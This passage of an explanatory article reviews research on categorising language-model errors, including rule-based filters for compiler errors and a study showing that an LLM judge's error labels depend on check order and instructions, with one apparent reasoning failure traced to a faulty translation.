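| MLIR programs | 51.7% | 74.2% | 22.0% | 49.2% |
| TypeScript programs | 16.5% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 94.1% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 24.3% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| Molecules in a chemical notation | 35.5% | 58.1% | 48.2% | 59.6% |
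| Summaries without private data | 48.8% | 92.7% | 32.3% | 90.8% |

Twenty short rules therefore describe about three-quarters of Qwen's MLIR errors, but the rules learned for SQL describe only about a quarter of its SQL errors. These percentages are minimums for what a person could describe, because some errors are easy to state in English but hard to express as a filter that checks unfinished text. For example, Llama often referred to a database column called "status", which did not exist. The database did have a column called "statusId", so a filter that finds "status" in unfinished text can't tell whether the model is about to write the valid name.

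Formal languages are a favourable case because a compiler identifies every invalid program, reports the reason and is always consistent. The mistake is often a particular word or symbol that a program can search for. The filters also caught most of the errors in the summaries, which are in ordinary English, probably because the researchers had a list of the private details and could check for them exactly. Wrong steps in a mathematical argument can't be checked for in these ways.

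Even in programs, the compiler detects only some of the errors, since a program that compiles can still do the wrong thing. The filters raised the compile rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B's TypeScript programs from 16% to 70%, and the model also solved more of the programming tasks. With the filters, the other models solved at most two more of the 50 tasks.

The TypeScript results show that filters can catch every error without separating wrong answers from right ones. One filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any answer that begins with blank space, because Qwen's answers that began this way almost always failed. When the researchers applied Qwen's filters to Gemma 3 12B, they caught 100% of Gemma's errors. But Gemma often put blank lines before valid programs too, so the blank-space filter flagged most of its output, right or wrong, just as "zebras with people" fitted many successes as well as all the failures.

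Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that most failures fall into a few types when a system has fixed tasks, tools and standards, but not across all possible uses of language models. As evidence, they cite ErrorAtlas's 17 categories and a study in which two error types covered 86% of the failures of 14 models on a programming benchmark. One of the two was "AssertionError", which on such benchmarks usually means only that a program failed a test, so the label doesn't explain why it failed.

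The number of categories is also weak evidence, because ErrorMap's settings cap it at 25. Arbuzov and colleagues themselves warn that researchers choose the categories, which only approximate the underlying causes. They suggest measuring how many new types appear as researchers examine more failures from one fixed system, which would be more informative than counting categories in a finished list.

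### When judges agree on the answer but not the error type

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested whether judges assign error types consistently. Twelve language models solved school-level mathematics problems in up to eleven languages. The problems were variations on only eight basic structures. Claude Sonnet 5 then inspected 2,316 answers, of which 1,546 were wrong, and looked for evidence of several error types. Two of them matter most here:

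- Compositional collapse means that the model notices a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misuses it.
- Reasoning drift means that the early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that spreads through the rest.

Many answers fit the definitions of both collapse and drift. The inspector found evidence for more than one type in 50.1% of the failures, nearly always these two. The overlap was greatest among the weakest models. Among the eight models that got at least 10% of the problems right, it was 38.7%.

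The procedure checked for the types in a fixed order and assigned each failure the first type for which it found evidence. When it checked for collapse first, collapse was the most common type for all twelve models. When Beesetty put drift first and changed nothing else, drift became the most common type for eleven of them. Across all possible orders, collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. A reader who saw only one of these figures couldn't tell how heavily it depended on the arbitrary choice of order.

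Native speakers of the eleven languages then judged 179 of the answers. They received a definition of collapse and an example, but not the inspector's verdicts. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The speakers and the inspector had a kappa of 0.932 on whether the final answer was correct, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They agreed on whether a wrong answer showed collapse in 72 of 142 cases, or 50.7%. The inspector judged that the answer showed collapse in 66.2% of these cases and the speakers in 36.6%, so chance alone would produce 45.7% agreement, and kappa was only 0.093.

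This could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language judge the same 142 answers, and also gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions that the people had received:

| Comparison | Answers | κ for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| First speakers and original inspector | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second speakers and original inspector | 121 | 0.094 |
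| First and second speakers | 121 | 0.659 |
| First speakers and inspector with the human instructions | 106 | 0.537 |
| Second speakers and inspector with the human instructions | 106 | 0.636 |

People applied the category fairly consistently, and so did the same language model once it had better instructions. Johnson and colleagues found more disagreement between readers, but those readers had to come up with their own descriptions and had no definition to work from. The original inspector's prompt had a broader definition, no example, and a request to look for evidence of every error type, which may have encouraged the inspector to find some. The experiment changed all three at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

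The table leaves out answers that the second speakers or the reworded inspector marked "unclear". The second speakers marked 21 answers this way, and counting them all as collapse would lower the agreement between speakers from 0.659 to 0.467. The two groups also saw the same example, so a different example might have led to less agreement or a different understanding of the category.

### A translation fault that looked like a reasoning failure

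The inspector reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the first native speakers did. Much of the excess came from one round with only two problems, and without that round the ratio was 1.17. Beesetty read the two problems and found that the Bengali and Chinese translations were missing a few necessary words.

One version asks what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In English, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", which makes 702 spotted puppies, and the reference answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The two translations mention the 13 puppies but not their spots, so the right answer to the translated text is 99 out of 900, or 11%. Models typically gave this answer in Bengali. All twelve models scored 0% on these problems in both languages.

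The inspector compared the answers with the reference and found collapse in 27 of the 32 cases it examined in the two languages. The two groups of speakers found it in 4 and 8 cases. One speaker in the second group noted, unprompted, that the problem never mentioned spots on Ibrahim's puppies. A developer who trusted the inspector might have concluded that language models lose track of details in Bengali, and collected more Bengali training data instead of correcting the faulty translation.

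An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation missed this fault because every number was still there. It did catch another fault, in a Chinese problem that left out the number of vacant apartments. Nobody knows how many similar faults remain in the benchmark.

### How far the criticism reaches

Beesetty did not test ErrorAtlas and says the results may not apply to other taxonomies. The study covers eight problem structures and examines agreement on only one error type. Each language had one judge per round, and Beesetty judged the Telugu answers in the first round.

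Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that error categories are "inherently soft". In their example, a model wrongly claims that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, which could be a factual error or a confusion about what different molecules do. ErrorMap looks for the first major error instead of checking categories in a fixed order. This provides a reason for choosing one type over another, but judges can disagree about which error came first or was major, as the problem with the cubes shows.

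A stronger reply is that totals can be accurate even when individual labels are not. On MMLU-Pro, ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors resembled one the benchmark's creators had made by hand. Beesetty accepts that this can happen, and the study contains an example. Outside the faulty round, the inspector found collapse in 56.5% of the failures and the first speakers in 48.2%, although their kappa was only 0.180. Similar totals may be enough for a rough comparison of two models, but a developer who wants to collect the failures of one type and train on them needs accurate individual labels, because otherwise the collection would include many failures of other types.

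The experiment with new instructions suggests that taxonomy builders can solve much of the problem with clear definitions and examples. They could also allow several types per failure and report how often the types overlap. For ErrorAtlas, two people could independently sort a few hundred of the 7,000 failures using the published definitions, to measure how much they agree with each other and with ErrorMap.
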